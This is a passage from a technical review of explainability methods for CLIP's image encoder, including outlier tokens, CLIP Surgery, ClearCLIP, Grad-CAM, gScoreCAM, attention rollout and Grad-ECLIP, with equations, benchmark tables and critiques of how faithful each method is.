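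In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and that fewer than ten of its neurons seem to drive them. By editing the activity of such neurons, they could place the outliers on any patch or move them into an extra blank token outside the image. Moving them out of the image left zero-shot classification accuracy unchanged. It also raised the mIoU of the class token's attention map on ImageNet images from 34.7 to 40.0, although pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. Setting the neurons to zero, which removes the outliers rather than moving them, lowered classification accuracy by about 20%.

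CLIP therefore needs the information in these tokens. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) provides further evidence. It replaces abnormal tokens with averages of their neighbours, but only at the second-to-last layer, because replacing them earlier lowered performance.

Whether a patch becomes an outlier depends on more than its own content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) made two crops of each of 1,000 images, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically, so that most patches had identical pixels in both. They measured how far the class token's attention would have to move across the grid to turn one crop's pattern into the other's. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the average was 5.4 patches for attention on outliers and 2.5 for attention on other patches. The crops share a 13 by 13 grid, in which two randomly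 chosen patches are about 6.8 patches apart on average, so this shift moved the outliers almost as far as random repositioning would have.

Ro and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each of CLIP's final patch tokens as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary had 24,576 features. Some features stayed on the same content when the crop shifted, while others jumped elsewhere. The table shows how strongly each group responded in ViT-B/16 and how well a linear model could segment ADE20K images after that group was removed. With all features present, the segmentation score was 25.87.

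| Features | Activation on outliers | Activation on other patches | Segmentation mIoU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 10.39 | 31.51 | 11.65 |
| Jump | 83.45 | 1.66 | 26.02 |

This supports Darcet and colleagues' account in CLIP, since the outliers contain mostly features with no fixed location, and segmentation does not need those features. The pattern is less clear in a larger version that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. There, the stable features responded more strongly to outliers than to other patches, and removing the jumping features still left the outliers with large norms. Ro and colleagues suggest that this model has learned local features for plain backgrounds, where outliers tend to form.

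Papers also differ on what counts as an outlier. Jiang and colleagues use a norm above 75 for OpenCLIP, and Ro and colleagues use 60 or 100 depending on the version of CLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% of norms. A percentile cutoff labels some tokens as outliers in every model, so it works for comparing two groups of tokens but can't show that a model has a distinct group of outliers.

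### Whether the outliers cause the spots

A large norm explains spots in attention maps better than spots in similarity maps. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's norm, so an outlier is bright in a similarity map only if its direction is close to the text's. Outliers plausibly meet this condition, because they store information about the whole image, and CLIP's training aligns whole-image information with matching texts.

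On this account, outliers should be brighter for texts that fit the image than for texts that don't. If a component shared by all texts causes the spots instead, they should be equally bright for both. The empty-string maps are evidence for the shared component, but both explanations could be true, since the outliers may be the patches most similar to that component. To test this directly, researchers could use Jiang and colleagues' method to move the outliers to other patches and see whether the spots in the empty-string map move with them.

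### ECLIP

Li and colleagues' first trained repair, ECLIP (Explainable CLIP), dates from their 2022 paper. It builds on their pooling experiment, which froze CLIP's encoders and trained a new pair of projection matrices, and adds weights to the max pooling. Training works as follows:

1. CLIP's frozen image encoder produces the final patch tokens *x<sub>j</sub>*.
2. The image-only model DINO processes the same image. Its last layer's attention, averaged over the parallel heads, gives each patch a weight *a<sub>j</sub>*.
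3. Masked max pooling multiplies each patch token by its weight, then takes the highest value of each channel *c* over all patches:

$$z_c=\max_j\,(a_j\,x_{jc})$$

4. The new matrices $\hat W$ and $\hat V$ project the pooled vector *z* and the text encoder's output *y* into a shared space. Training adjusts only these matrices, using CLIP's contrastive loss.

The weights make it more likely that a channel's maximum comes from a salient object. For example, a background patch with value 5 and weight 0.1 becomes 0.5, which is less than the 1.6 from an object patch with value 2 and weight 0.8. But if a channel is negative in every patch, the maximum is more likely to come from the background, because a small weight brings a negative value closer to zero.

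The score of patch *j* is the cosine similarity between $\hat W x_j$ and $\hat V y$, so drawing a map requires neither DINO nor pooling.

With ViT-B/16, weights from DINO raised the mIoU of max pooling from 35.45% to 45.52% and its contrast from 16.67% to 26.16%. Weights from MoCo v3, another image-only model, did almost as well. But ECLIP does not always beat simply reversing the map. On COCO with ViT-B/16, its mIoU was 23.39%, compared with 24.80% for the reversed map.

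Li and colleagues point out that ECLIP does not reduce CLIP's recognition accuracy. This is because CLIP's own score still uses the original projections, so the preserved accuracy doesn't show that the map, which uses the new ones, explains that score. DINO's weights also steer the new projections towards salient objects, so if CLIP recognised a boat mainly from the water, the map could still highlight the boat.

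### CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery, from the 2023 paper, needs no training. It makes three changes to how the patch tokens and their similarities are computed.

**Value-value attention.** This replaces the match between queries *Q* and keys *K* with the match between the values *V* themselves. With a scale factor κ, the two operations are

$$A_{qk}=\mathrm{softmax}(\kappa\,QK^{\top})\,V\qquad\qquad A_{vv}=\mathrm{softmax}(\kappa\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

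Each patch is guaranteed to match itself best only if all the value vectors have the same length. Otherwise, a patch's value vector can have a larger dot product with a much longer vector than with itself.

Value-value attention may also leave outliers in place. In *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Shao, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that a few "global" patches in CLIP's deeper layers attract most of the attention from the class token and the other patches. They replaced this attention with the cosine similarity between patches, which ignores differences in vector length. Ordinary patches then attended to patches with related content, but the global patches resembled one another and formed their own clusters, which the method had to detect and discard as noise.

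Li and colleagues compared the output of each part of the encoder, read at the class token, with the embeddings of the correct labels. The feed-forward networks were further from the final prediction than the attention layers were. The last feed-forward network had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the correct labels, less than CLIP's final similarity to incorrect ones. CLIP Surgery therefore produces its map through a second path that omits these networks.

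The original path runs as usual and produces the tokens *x<sub>i</sub>* that enter each layer *i*. A second path branches off at layer *d*, which Li and colleagues set to 7. If *f<sub>vv</sub>* stands for value-value attention followed by the layer's usual output projection, the second path ends with

$$\hat x=x_d+\sum_{i\ge d}f_{vv}(x_i)$$

Every *x<sub>i</sub>* in the sum comes from the original path, so no layer processes the output of a modified layer. The choice of *d* matters little, as varying it from 1 to 10 on COCO changed the contrast by 0.42 percentage points.

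**Subtraction of the mean across labels.** This step, which Li and colleagues call feature surgery, targets the redundant features. It multiplies each patch vector by each label's text vector, channel by channel, and computes a weighted mean of these products over all the labels. It then subtracts that mean and adds up the channels. Labels that fit the whole image better get more weight. The published version takes several equations, but they reduce to one line. With all vectors scaled to length 1, *u* as the image embedding and *v<sub>k</sub>* as the embedding of label *k*, the score of patch *j* for label *t* is

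$$S_{jt}=x_j\cdot\Big(v_t-\sum_k p_k v_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\gamma\,u\cdot v_k}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma\,u\cdot v_l}}$$

Feature surgery subtracts an average text embedding from the embedding of each label. Li and colleagues set γ to 2, which keeps the weights nearly even. A label whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets only 1.22 times the weight.

Suppose the labels are "dog", "car" and "tree", with equal weights. A patch on the dog has similarities of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18, while a patch of sky has 0.28 for all three. The original map for "dog" therefore scores the sky higher than the dog. Subtracting each patch's mean similarity, 0.20 for the dog and 0.28 for the sky, leaves the dog patch with 0.04 and the sky patch with 0.

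The map for a label therefore depends on the other labels in the list. With only two labels, "dog" and "grass", the formula makes the map for "dog" proportional to $x_j\cdot(v_{\text{dog}}-v_{\text{grass}})$ and the map for "grass" proportional to the negative of this. After rescaling, each map is the reverse of the other, whatever the image contains. Each map shows which regions favour one label over the alternatives, whereas CLIP's similarity score for an image and a text involves no alternatives. When there is only one text, CLIP Surgery subtracts the empty-string map instead.

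### What each change contributes

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context.

| Version | Contrast (mSC, %) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76 |
| Value-value attention and second path | 31.15 | 43.47 |
| The same, with the mean subtracted | 34.32 | 46.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the changes to the architecture. Subtracting the mean adds about three points to each measure. Both measures average over large regions, so a few bright patches barely affect them, and the spots may have been a bigger problem than that gain suggests.

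A second set of tests varied the architecture. Using value-value attention in many layers, instead of only in the last, lowered the contrast from 29.13% to −7.73%, because later layers then received inputs unlike those they were trained on. Adding the second path raised the contrast to 32.30%, and leaving out its feed-forward networks raised it to 34.32%. The full method, which also subtracts the mean, has this same score of 34.32%, so the other versions in this set may subtract the mean too. If so, the 29.13% is partly due to the subtraction and not only to the change to the last layer.

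CLIP Surgery also beats the earlier repairs with ViT-B/16:

| Method | VOC 2012 mIoU | VOC 2012 contrast | PASCAL Context mIoU | PASCAL Context contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed map | 37.36 | 18.51 | 33.25 | 18.21 |
| ECLIP | 48.46 | 28.83 | 30.34 | 14.43 |
| CLIP Surgery | 55.78 | 41.64 | 46.28 | 34.32 |

The contrast was positive for all five versions of CLIP on all four datasets, and never lower than 28%.

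The repaired patch tokens are also useful for segmentation, where each patch receives the label with the highest similarity. CLIP Surgery reached an mIoU of 29.3 on PASCAL Context, 21.9 on COCO-Stuff and 31.4 on Cityscapes. MaskCLIP, a simpler method in which each patch keeps only its own value vector, reached 22.4, 15.3 and 22.7. CLIP Surgery also outperformed several methods that require training, such as SegCLIP, which scored 24.7 on PASCAL Context. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect these results, because it lowers every label's score in a patch by the same amount and leaves the highest-scoring label unchanged.

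The subtraction does help to decide which of many labels apply to a whole image. It raised mean average precision on PASCAL Context from 47.09% to 52.61% when applied to the class token. But it also replaced the softmax step, which lowers one label's score as another's rises, a disadvantage when several labels are correct. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping softmax instead of from removing redundant features.

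### ClearCLIP and the residual connection

ClearCLIP is based on Lan and colleagues' argument that the last layer's residual connection is the main source of noise. A few channels in that residual have oversized values, which is a different problem from outlier tokens, where a few patches have large norms.

The method makes three changes to the last layer. It removes the residual connection, removes the feed-forward network, and compares queries with queries in the attention step. The patch tokens are then

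$$X=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(QQ^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V\big)$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a query vector. Starting from query-query attention in ViT-B/16, removing the residual raised the average mIoU over five segmentation datasets from 27.3 to 33.7. Removing the feed-forward network as well raised it to 37.5, although removing that network alone did not help.

Lan and colleagues' results also make it possible to separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the other two changes:

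| Attention in the last layer | Residual and feed-forward network kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key (original) | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Either change alone adds about 15 points, and the two together add 25. Replacing the attention pattern helps this model as much as removing the residual does, so it is an overstatement to call the residual the main source of noise. The claim fits ViT-L/14 better because its residual is much larger. With that model, SCLIP, which changes the attention but keeps the residual, averaged 23.6, while ClearCLIP averaged 34.5.

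This may also help explain why CLIP Surgery works on ViT-L/14. Its second path keeps a residual but takes it from layer 7. Lan and colleagues found that in ViT-B/16 the largest values in the residual grow with depth and are nearly 90 times as high in the last layer as in the early ones. If ViT-L/14 behaves similarly, the second path avoids most of that growth.

Deng, Yang and colleagues argue in *ResCLIP* that replacing query-key (cross-correlation) attention with query-query or key-key comparisons overlooks what the original attention can contribute.

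### Whether a map from an altered network explains CLIP

Zhao and colleagues argue that the new projection layers trained for ECLIP add parameters that are themselves opaque, and that CLIP Surgery's changes to the architecture make the explanation harder to interpret. They also note that similarity maps come from a forward pass alone, so the features a map highlights may not have affected CLIP's prediction. In their examples, CLIP Surgery's maps still had a noisy background and bright points unrelated to the text.

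Li and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write in their 2023 paper that methods with extra training or layers, including their own ECLIP, do not explain the original CLIP. They defend CLIP Surgery on the grounds that it copies every weight from the official model and requires no training.

The same weights can still compute a different function if the computation is rearranged. In Li and colleagues' tests, one set of weights gave a contrast of −16.73%, −7.73% or 34.32% depending on the arrangement. Because the weights are copied, the map cannot reflect anything learned from new data, but it may not show what the original arrangement used.

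The last layer shows what the altered and original computations have in common. Let *c<sub>k</sub>* be the similarity to the text of patch *k*'s value vector, after all the projections. Leaving out normalisation and the division into heads, the last layer's attention adds the first quantity below to CLIP's score, while value-value attention in that layer gives patch *j* the second:

$$\text{score: }\sum_k\alpha_{0k}\,c_k\qquad\qquad\text{map at patch }j\text{: }\sum_k\beta_{jk}\,c_k$$

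The map is built from quantities that enter the score, but it replaces α<sub>0k</sub>, the class token's attention to each patch, with β<sub>jk</sub>, the similarity between patches. Suppose each patch in one region has *c* = 0.5 and a class-token weight of 0.001, while each patch in another has *c* = 0.2 and a weight of 0.1. If each region's patches attend only to one another, the map shows the first region as brighter, even though each of its patches contributes 0.0005 to the score and each patch in the second contributes 0.02. Such a map can show where CLIP's features match the word "dog" without showing which of those places affected the score.

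If the class token draws heavily on an outlier token in the sky, a bright spot there correctly shows that this token contributes to the score. The spot may still mislead readers about which part of the image mattered, because the outlier may have collected its information from the dog in earlier layers. In that case, removing the spot makes the map more accurate about the pixels but hides a step that CLIP's computation depends on.

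One way to test whether an alteration preserves the model's behaviour is to compare classification accuracy before and after. Jiang and colleagues also change the network when they relocate the outliers, but their altered network classifies images as accurately as the original. Comparing the scores for each image would be a stronger test, because two networks can be equally accurate and still give the same image different scores. CLIP Surgery hasn't passed even the accuracy test, because it still classifies images with the original path and draws its maps from the altered one.

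## Gradient, attention and relevance maps computed from CLIP's score

Similarity maps compare patches with the text whether or not CLIP's score depends on those patches. Other methods start from the computation that produces the score. They measure how the score responds to changes inside the image encoder, follow the encoder's attention, or combine the two.

This does not guarantee that a map highlights the named object. Li and colleagues tested several of these methods on VOC 2012, measuring the contrast between object and background (mSC) and the map's overlap with the object (mIoU), both in per cent. Two of the methods do not apply to the ResNet version of CLIP.

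| Method | ResNet-50 mSC | ResNet-50 mIoU | ViT-B/16 mSC | ViT-B/16 mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | −27.88 | 17.78 | −19.86 | 17.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.76 | 22.93 | −14.51 | 17.90 |
| gScoreCAM | 33.69 | 48.53 | 1.59 | 11.33 |
| Partial LRP | – | – | 8.88 | 31.73 |
| Bi-Modal (GAME) | – | – | 6.76 | 30.64 |

On the transformer, none of these methods reaches the 18.51% contrast of a simple reversed similarity map. Both measures are higher when a map matches human outlines, so a low value could also mean that CLIP relied on the background. But the methods give widely different results for the same model and images, so they cannot all be showing what CLIP relied on.

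### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM takes the features of one layer, weights each channel by its effect on the score, and adds up the weighted channels. If *x<sub>jc</sub>* is channel *c* at position *j*, *N* the number of positions and *S* the matching score, the weights and the map are

$$w_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{jc}}\qquad\qquad G_j=\max\Big(0,\sum_c w_c\,x_{jc}\Big)$$

The text affects the map through *S*, because changing the text changes the gradients. The features come from the last convolutional layer in a ResNet, and from the patch tokens, arranged in their grid, in a transformer.

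The final patch tokens of a transformer can't be used to compute the map, because they have no effect on the score. Their gradients are all zero, so the map would be blank. The tokens that enter the last layer do affect the score, so Zhao and colleagues use the output of the penultimate layer, as do Chen, Li and colleagues in *gScoreCAM*.

Even there, Grad-CAM has a mathematical problem. The last layer normalises each patch token before using it, so doubling a token's length has almost no effect on the score. The gradient for a patch must therefore be at right angles to the patch token itself:

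$$\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{jc}}\,x_{jc}\approx 0$$

Grad-CAM multiplies patch *j* by the average gradient over all patches, and by this equation patch *j*'s own gradient contributes nothing. The patch's brightness therefore depends only on how changes in the *other* patches affect the score. CLIP's ResNet versions have no such normalisation between the last convolutional layer and the attention pooling, which may be part of why Grad-CAM does better on them.

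Grad-CAM does only slightly better, though, and Chen and colleagues examined its channel weights to find out why. They used RN50x16, a large ResNet version of CLIP whose last convolutional layer has 3,072 channels. They measured each channel's overlap with the named object across a range of thresholds, then averaged these overlaps using each method's weights. Equal weights gave 0.0380 and Grad-CAM's weights gave 0.0390. The test overstates even this small advantage because it discards negative weights, and about 47% of Grad-CAM's weights are negative.

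Grad-CAM's weights are therefore only slightly higher for channels that respond to the object than for other channels. The weights could still accurately reflect how much each channel affects the score, since a channel can affect the score even if its activations don't overlap the object.

### gScoreCAM

gScoreCAM replaces gradients with a direct test of each channel, and uses gradients only to choose which channels to test. It works as follows:

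1. CLIP processes the image and text once, which gives the channels of the chosen layer. A backward pass gives their gradients.
2. The method averages each channel's gradient over all positions and keeps the 300 channels with the highest averages.
3. It enlarges each of these channels to the size of the image and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible.
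4. CLIP scores each of the 300 masked images against the text.
5. These scores, after a softmax, become the weights for adding up the 300 channels.

An earlier method, ScoreCAM, does this for all the channels. On the overlap test, gScoreCAM's weights reached 0.0936 and ScoreCAM's 0.0881. Chen and colleagues also drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with the true box. The table gives the accuracy in per cent and the time per image.

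| Method | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 0.21 |
| ScoreCAM, all 3,072 channels | 57.78 | 20.43 | 55.75 |
| gScoreCAM, top 300 channels | 56.61 | 20.83 | 7.40 |
| 300 random channels | 55.12 | 18.55 | – |

Randomly chosen channels achieve most of the improvement over Grad-CAM, so choosing channels by their gradients adds little accuracy. ImageNet-v2 is also an easy test because its objects are usually central. A blurred blob in the middle of every image scores 52.5%, well above Grad-CAM.

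Given a picture of an apple with a paper label that reads "iPod", CLIP assigns "iPod" a probability of 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%. The gScoreCAM maps for the different texts highlight different parts of the picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP can tell the objects apart and errs only because it has to choose a single label. The maps support the claim that CLIP can tell the objects apart, but they can't show why "iPod" scores higher, because separate maps don't show the relative strength of the evidence for each text.

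gScoreCAM does not transfer well to transformers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The channels of a ResNet's last layer come out of a ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero, so they can serve as masks. The channels of a transformer's patch tokens can be positive or negative and need not mark out a region. This may explain the fall in contrast from 33.69% on ResNet-50 to 1.59% on ViT-B/16. The results on ResNets also vary. With ResNet-50 on COCO, Li and colleagues measured an overlap of 12.98% for gScoreCAM and 13.11% for Grad-CAM.

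### Attention rollout

The attention weights in a transformer's last layer show which tokens the class token draws on, but by then each token has already mixed in content from others. Attention rollout tries to trace this mixing back to the original patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads of each layer *l* to get a matrix *A<sup>(l)</sup>*. They add the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results across all *L* layers:

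$$\hat A^{(l)}=0.5\,A^{(l)}+0.5\,I\qquad\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The map is the class token's row of *R*. Suppose an encoder has two layers. In the first, a sky patch gives 0.8 of its attention to a dog patch, and in the second, the class token gives 0.6 of its attention to that sky patch. With both weights halved, the route from the class token through the sky patch to the dog patch adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the dog patch's value in the map.

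These equations don't include the text, so the maps for "dog" and "car" are identical. The same limitation applies to classifiers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates how much each token contributes to the class token, regardless of which category scores highest.

Rollout also ignores what the tokens contain, so a patch that lowers the score can look as important as one that raises it if the class token attends to it strongly. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. In a small language model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, rollout's final-layer ranking of words correlated at 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. In a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout's correlation with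 input gradients was only 0.13.

### Chefer's relevance method

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, keep the idea of multiplying across layers but bring in the score. Li and colleagues call their method Bi-Modal, and Zhao and colleagues call it GAME. In each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

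$$\bar A=\mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\big]\qquad\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

Here ∇*A* is ∂*S*/∂*A*, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and *h* runs over the heads. *R* starts as the identity matrix because each token initially contains only itself. The method applies the update from the first layer to the last and reads the map from the class token's row. Because the gradients depend on the text, "dog" and "car" now give different maps.

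The original method has further rules for models in which image and text tokens attend to each other. CLIP needs only this rule because each of its encoders attends only to its own tokens.

Multiplying attention weights by their gradients makes the map depend heavily on where the attention already is. Suppose the class token gives one patch an attention weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, and another patch a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 0.4. The products are 0.01 and 0.0004, so the first patch is 25 times as bright, even though a small increase in attention to the second would raise the score 20 times as much as the same increase to the first.

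Attention in CLIP is often this uneven. Zhao and colleagues attribute the confusing maps they got from both rollout and GAME to sparse attention in some layers. The small product is reasonable as an account of a single layer, since little information reached the class token from the second patch. But the attention may go to an outlier token in the background whose content came from the object in earlier layers. To show the object, GAME would have to trace that content back through those layers, where it again relies on products of attention weights and gradients.

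Partial LRP, which uses relevance propagation to weight only the last layer's attention heads, had slightly higher contrast and overlap than GAME on VOC 2012. Tracing relevance through every layer therefore did not make the maps more plausible.

### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP to combine gradients with the part of the last layer that feeds the class token. If *V<sub>j</sub>* is the value vector of token *j* and α<sub>0j</sub> the class token's attention weight on it, the attention step gives the class token

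$$o=\sum_j\alpha_{0j}V_j$$

The derivation approximates the score as a weighted sum of the channels of *o*. It chooses the weights so that a small change in *o* changes the approximation as much as it changes the real score, which makes each weight a gradient:

$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second divides this approximate score among the tokens:

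$$S\approx\sum_j\alpha_{0j}\sum_c w_c V_{jc}$$

Each patch's term is the attention it receives multiplied by how far its value vector pushes the score up. A map of these terms would look much like the raw attention map, however, because the softmax makes a few attention weights very large and the rest tiny. Zhao and colleagues argue that useful information in other patches then disappears from view, so they replace the softmax with a "loosened" weight λ<sub>j</sub>. It rescales the match between the class token's query *q* and the patch's key *k<sub>j</sub>* to run from 0 to 1:

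$$\lambda_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j-\min_i q\cdot k_i}{\max_i q\cdot k_i-\min_i q\cdot k_i}\qquad\qquad H_j=\max\Big(0,\lambda_j\sum_c w_c V_{jc}\Big)$$

Suppose four patches have scaled matches of 10, 6, 5 and 2. The softmax gives the first patch a weight of 0.975 and the second 0.018, while Grad-ECLIP's loosened weights are 1 and 0.5. If the second patch's value vector raises the score four times as strongly as the first's, the first patch is about 14 times as bright as the second with softmax weights, but only half as bright with Grad-ECLIP's. The loosened map therefore no longer divides the score among the patches. It favours patches that would support the text if the class token attended to them more evenly.

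For images, Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer. Adding maps from earlier layers worsened the deletion and insertion results. The same steps work for the words of a text, with the end-of-sentence token replacing the class token. For text, summing the maps from the last eight layers gave the best results.

### Deletion and insertion results

Zhao and colleagues tested the maps on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using ViT-B/16 and the correct category as the text. At each of 100 steps, they deleted or inserted the next 0.5% of pixels in the map's ranking and recorded how often CLIP chose the correct category. On COCO, they measured how often CLIP found the right image for a caption. The table shows these accuracies averaged over the steps. The gap is insertion minus deletion, so a larger gap is better.

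| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet gap | COCO deletion | COCO insertion | COCO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.171 | 0.125 | −0.046 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.195 | 0.129 | −0.065 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.172 | 0.103 | −0.069 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.171 | 0.154 | −0.017 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
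| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.142 | −0.037 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.033 |
| Grad-ECLIP, all λ = 1 | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.001 |

Grad-ECLIP had the largest gap on both datasets. It also had the largest gap, 0.051, when the task was to find the right caption for an image. On that task, however, MaskCLIP did slightly better on deletion (0.152 against Grad-ECLIP's 0.155), and GAME did slightly better on insertion (0.210 against 0.206).

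The last row shows how much the loosened weights contribute. Without them, most of the advantage remains on ImageNet, so that part comes from combining gradients with value vectors, but on COCO the advantage almost disappears.

A negative gap here doesn't mean that a map is worse than chance, because the tests stop when half the pixels have changed. A random ranking, which the comparison does not include, would probably have a negative gap too.

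### Why CLIP Surgery matches Grad-ECLIP only on insertion

CLIP Surgery computes its similarity map from an altered copy of the network. On ImageNet, it matches Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does much worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor deletion result to its flat maps, which give nearly the same high value to the whole object. The first deletions therefore often miss the pixels that matter most, and accuracy falls slowly.

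A flat map should also be slow to reveal the most important pixels during insertion, so flatness alone is not a full explanation. Redundancy in the image could account for the rest. Suppose an object covers eight patches, two of which show a dog's head, and CLIP recognises the dog whenever at least one head patch is visible. With a map that ranks the head patches first, CLIP recognises the dog after one insertion and stops recognising it after two deletions. A flat map that orders the eight patches at random needs three insertions and six deletions on average. That is two extra insertions but four extra deletions, because insertion has to reveal only one head patch, while deletion has to remove both.

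The tie on insertion is also specific to ImageNet, since CLIP Surgery falls behind on that measure too with COCO's longer captions. When the ImageNet text names the category CLIP predicted instead of the correct one, CLIP Surgery is slightly ahead on insertion, at 0.373 against 0.367. Zhao and colleagues report that neither this difference nor the one for correct categories is statistically significant. But their tests pair up the steps of the two curves, and neighbouring steps share almost all their pixels, so the p-values are poor evidence for or against a real difference.

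The flatness of CLIP Surgery's maps also shows in localisation tests. Zhao and colleagues used 12,419 images from ImageNet-S, where the objects are outlined. The table gives the percentage of images in which the map's brightest point lies on the object, the percentage of the map's total brightness that lies on it, and two measures of overlap, also in per cent.

| Method | Brightest point on object | Brightness on object | Pixel accuracy | Mask IoU |
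|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 12.19 | 13.21 | 2.78 | 0.13 |
| Rollout | 13.75 | 28.35 | 25.24 | 1.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.45 | 31.54 | 54.57 | 12.51 |
| GAME | 47.06 | 44.38 | 47.65 | 8.90 |
| CLIP Surgery | 57.59 | 39.83 | 75.46 | 34.71 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 88.99 | 59.97 | 70.56 | 28.69 |

Grad-ECLIP is best at putting its brightest point on the object, but CLIP Surgery is better at highlighting the whole object. This makes CLIP Surgery more suitable for outlining objects, even though its deletion score is worse.

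Grad-CAM's low score is partly due to its implementation. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, used the same dataset and encoder size and found that Grad-CAM's brightest point lay on the object 51.00% of the time, rather than 18.45%. Their figure for Grad-ECLIP, 86.61%, was close to the original. Taking the features before or after layer normalisation could affect the score, because Grad-CAM cancels a patch's own gradient only if it takes them before.

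Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people predict CLIP's scoring. They showed 34 participants images with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. But everyone answered the questions without maps first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066.

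### Whether Grad-ECLIP explains the original CLIP

CLIP divides each attention layer into parallel heads, each with its own softmax. Grad-ECLIP runs the last layer as a single head when it draws a map, although its derivation does not require this. Zhao and colleagues found that with the original heads, the map highlighted some of the named object's surroundings as well as the object, and that different heads highlighted different regions. They prefer the single head because its map concentrates on the object.

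That is a reason to find the map more plausible, but not more faithful. If CLIP's heads use the water around a boat, a map without the water omits part of what produced CLIP's score.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, show that switching the last attention layer of CLIP's image encoder to a single head changes CLIP's output. They computed the scores of two images with two texts before and after the switch.

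| Image and text | Original CLIP | Single head |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, text A (match) | 29.10 | 17.55 |
| Image B, text B (match) | 35.06 | 17.50 |
| Image B, text A (mismatch) | 16.26 | 22.53 |
| Image A, text B (mismatch) | 14.11 | 15.71 |

The altered model scores image B higher with the wrong text than with the right one, whereas the original model gets this pair right. The map still uses the altered model's gradients to explain the original model.

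They also prove that the gradient part of Grad-ECLIP is a quantity that attention-based methods already use. The class token's attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the gradient of the score with respect to one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\alpha_{0j}}=\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,V_{jc}=\sum_c w_cV_{jc}$$

The right-hand side is Grad-ECLIP's value for patch *j* before it is multiplied by the loosened weight λ<sub>j</sub>. For a single layer and head, GAME multiplies this gradient by the actual attention weight α<sub>0j</sub>, while Grad-ECLIP multiplies it by λ<sub>j</sub>. The gradient shows where *more* attention would raise the score, which need not be where the model attended. Cui and Fan argue that Grad-ECLIP highlights the regions the model should ideally attend to by playing down the actual attention.

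They also object that loosening can change how patches rank by attention. With a query of (1, 0), the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414) give matches of 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch receives more attention. The algorithm they analyse first scales queries and keys to length 1, which changes the matches to 0.8 and 0.707 and reverses the order. The published formula omits this step and only rescales the matches, which preserves the order, so the objection applies to the implementation but not to the derivation.

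Cui and Fan also propose that an explanation should align with the model's performance, so a good-looking map must be wrong if the model gives the pair a low score. This is less convincing, because a model can base a low score on the right region, and rescaling a map to its own maximum removes any information about how high the score was.

Because Grad-ECLIP alters the forward pass, its values are not contributions to CLIP's score, but this doesn't invalidate its deletion and insertion results. Those tests measure CLIP's output on altered images, so they can show that a ranking is useful regardless of how the method produced it. Grad-ECLIP could also keep the original heads, as Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP's image embedding does when it sums each patch's contribution to the class token through each head. Testing that version under the same protocol would show how much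 of Grad-ECLIP's result depends on using a single head.

### M2IB

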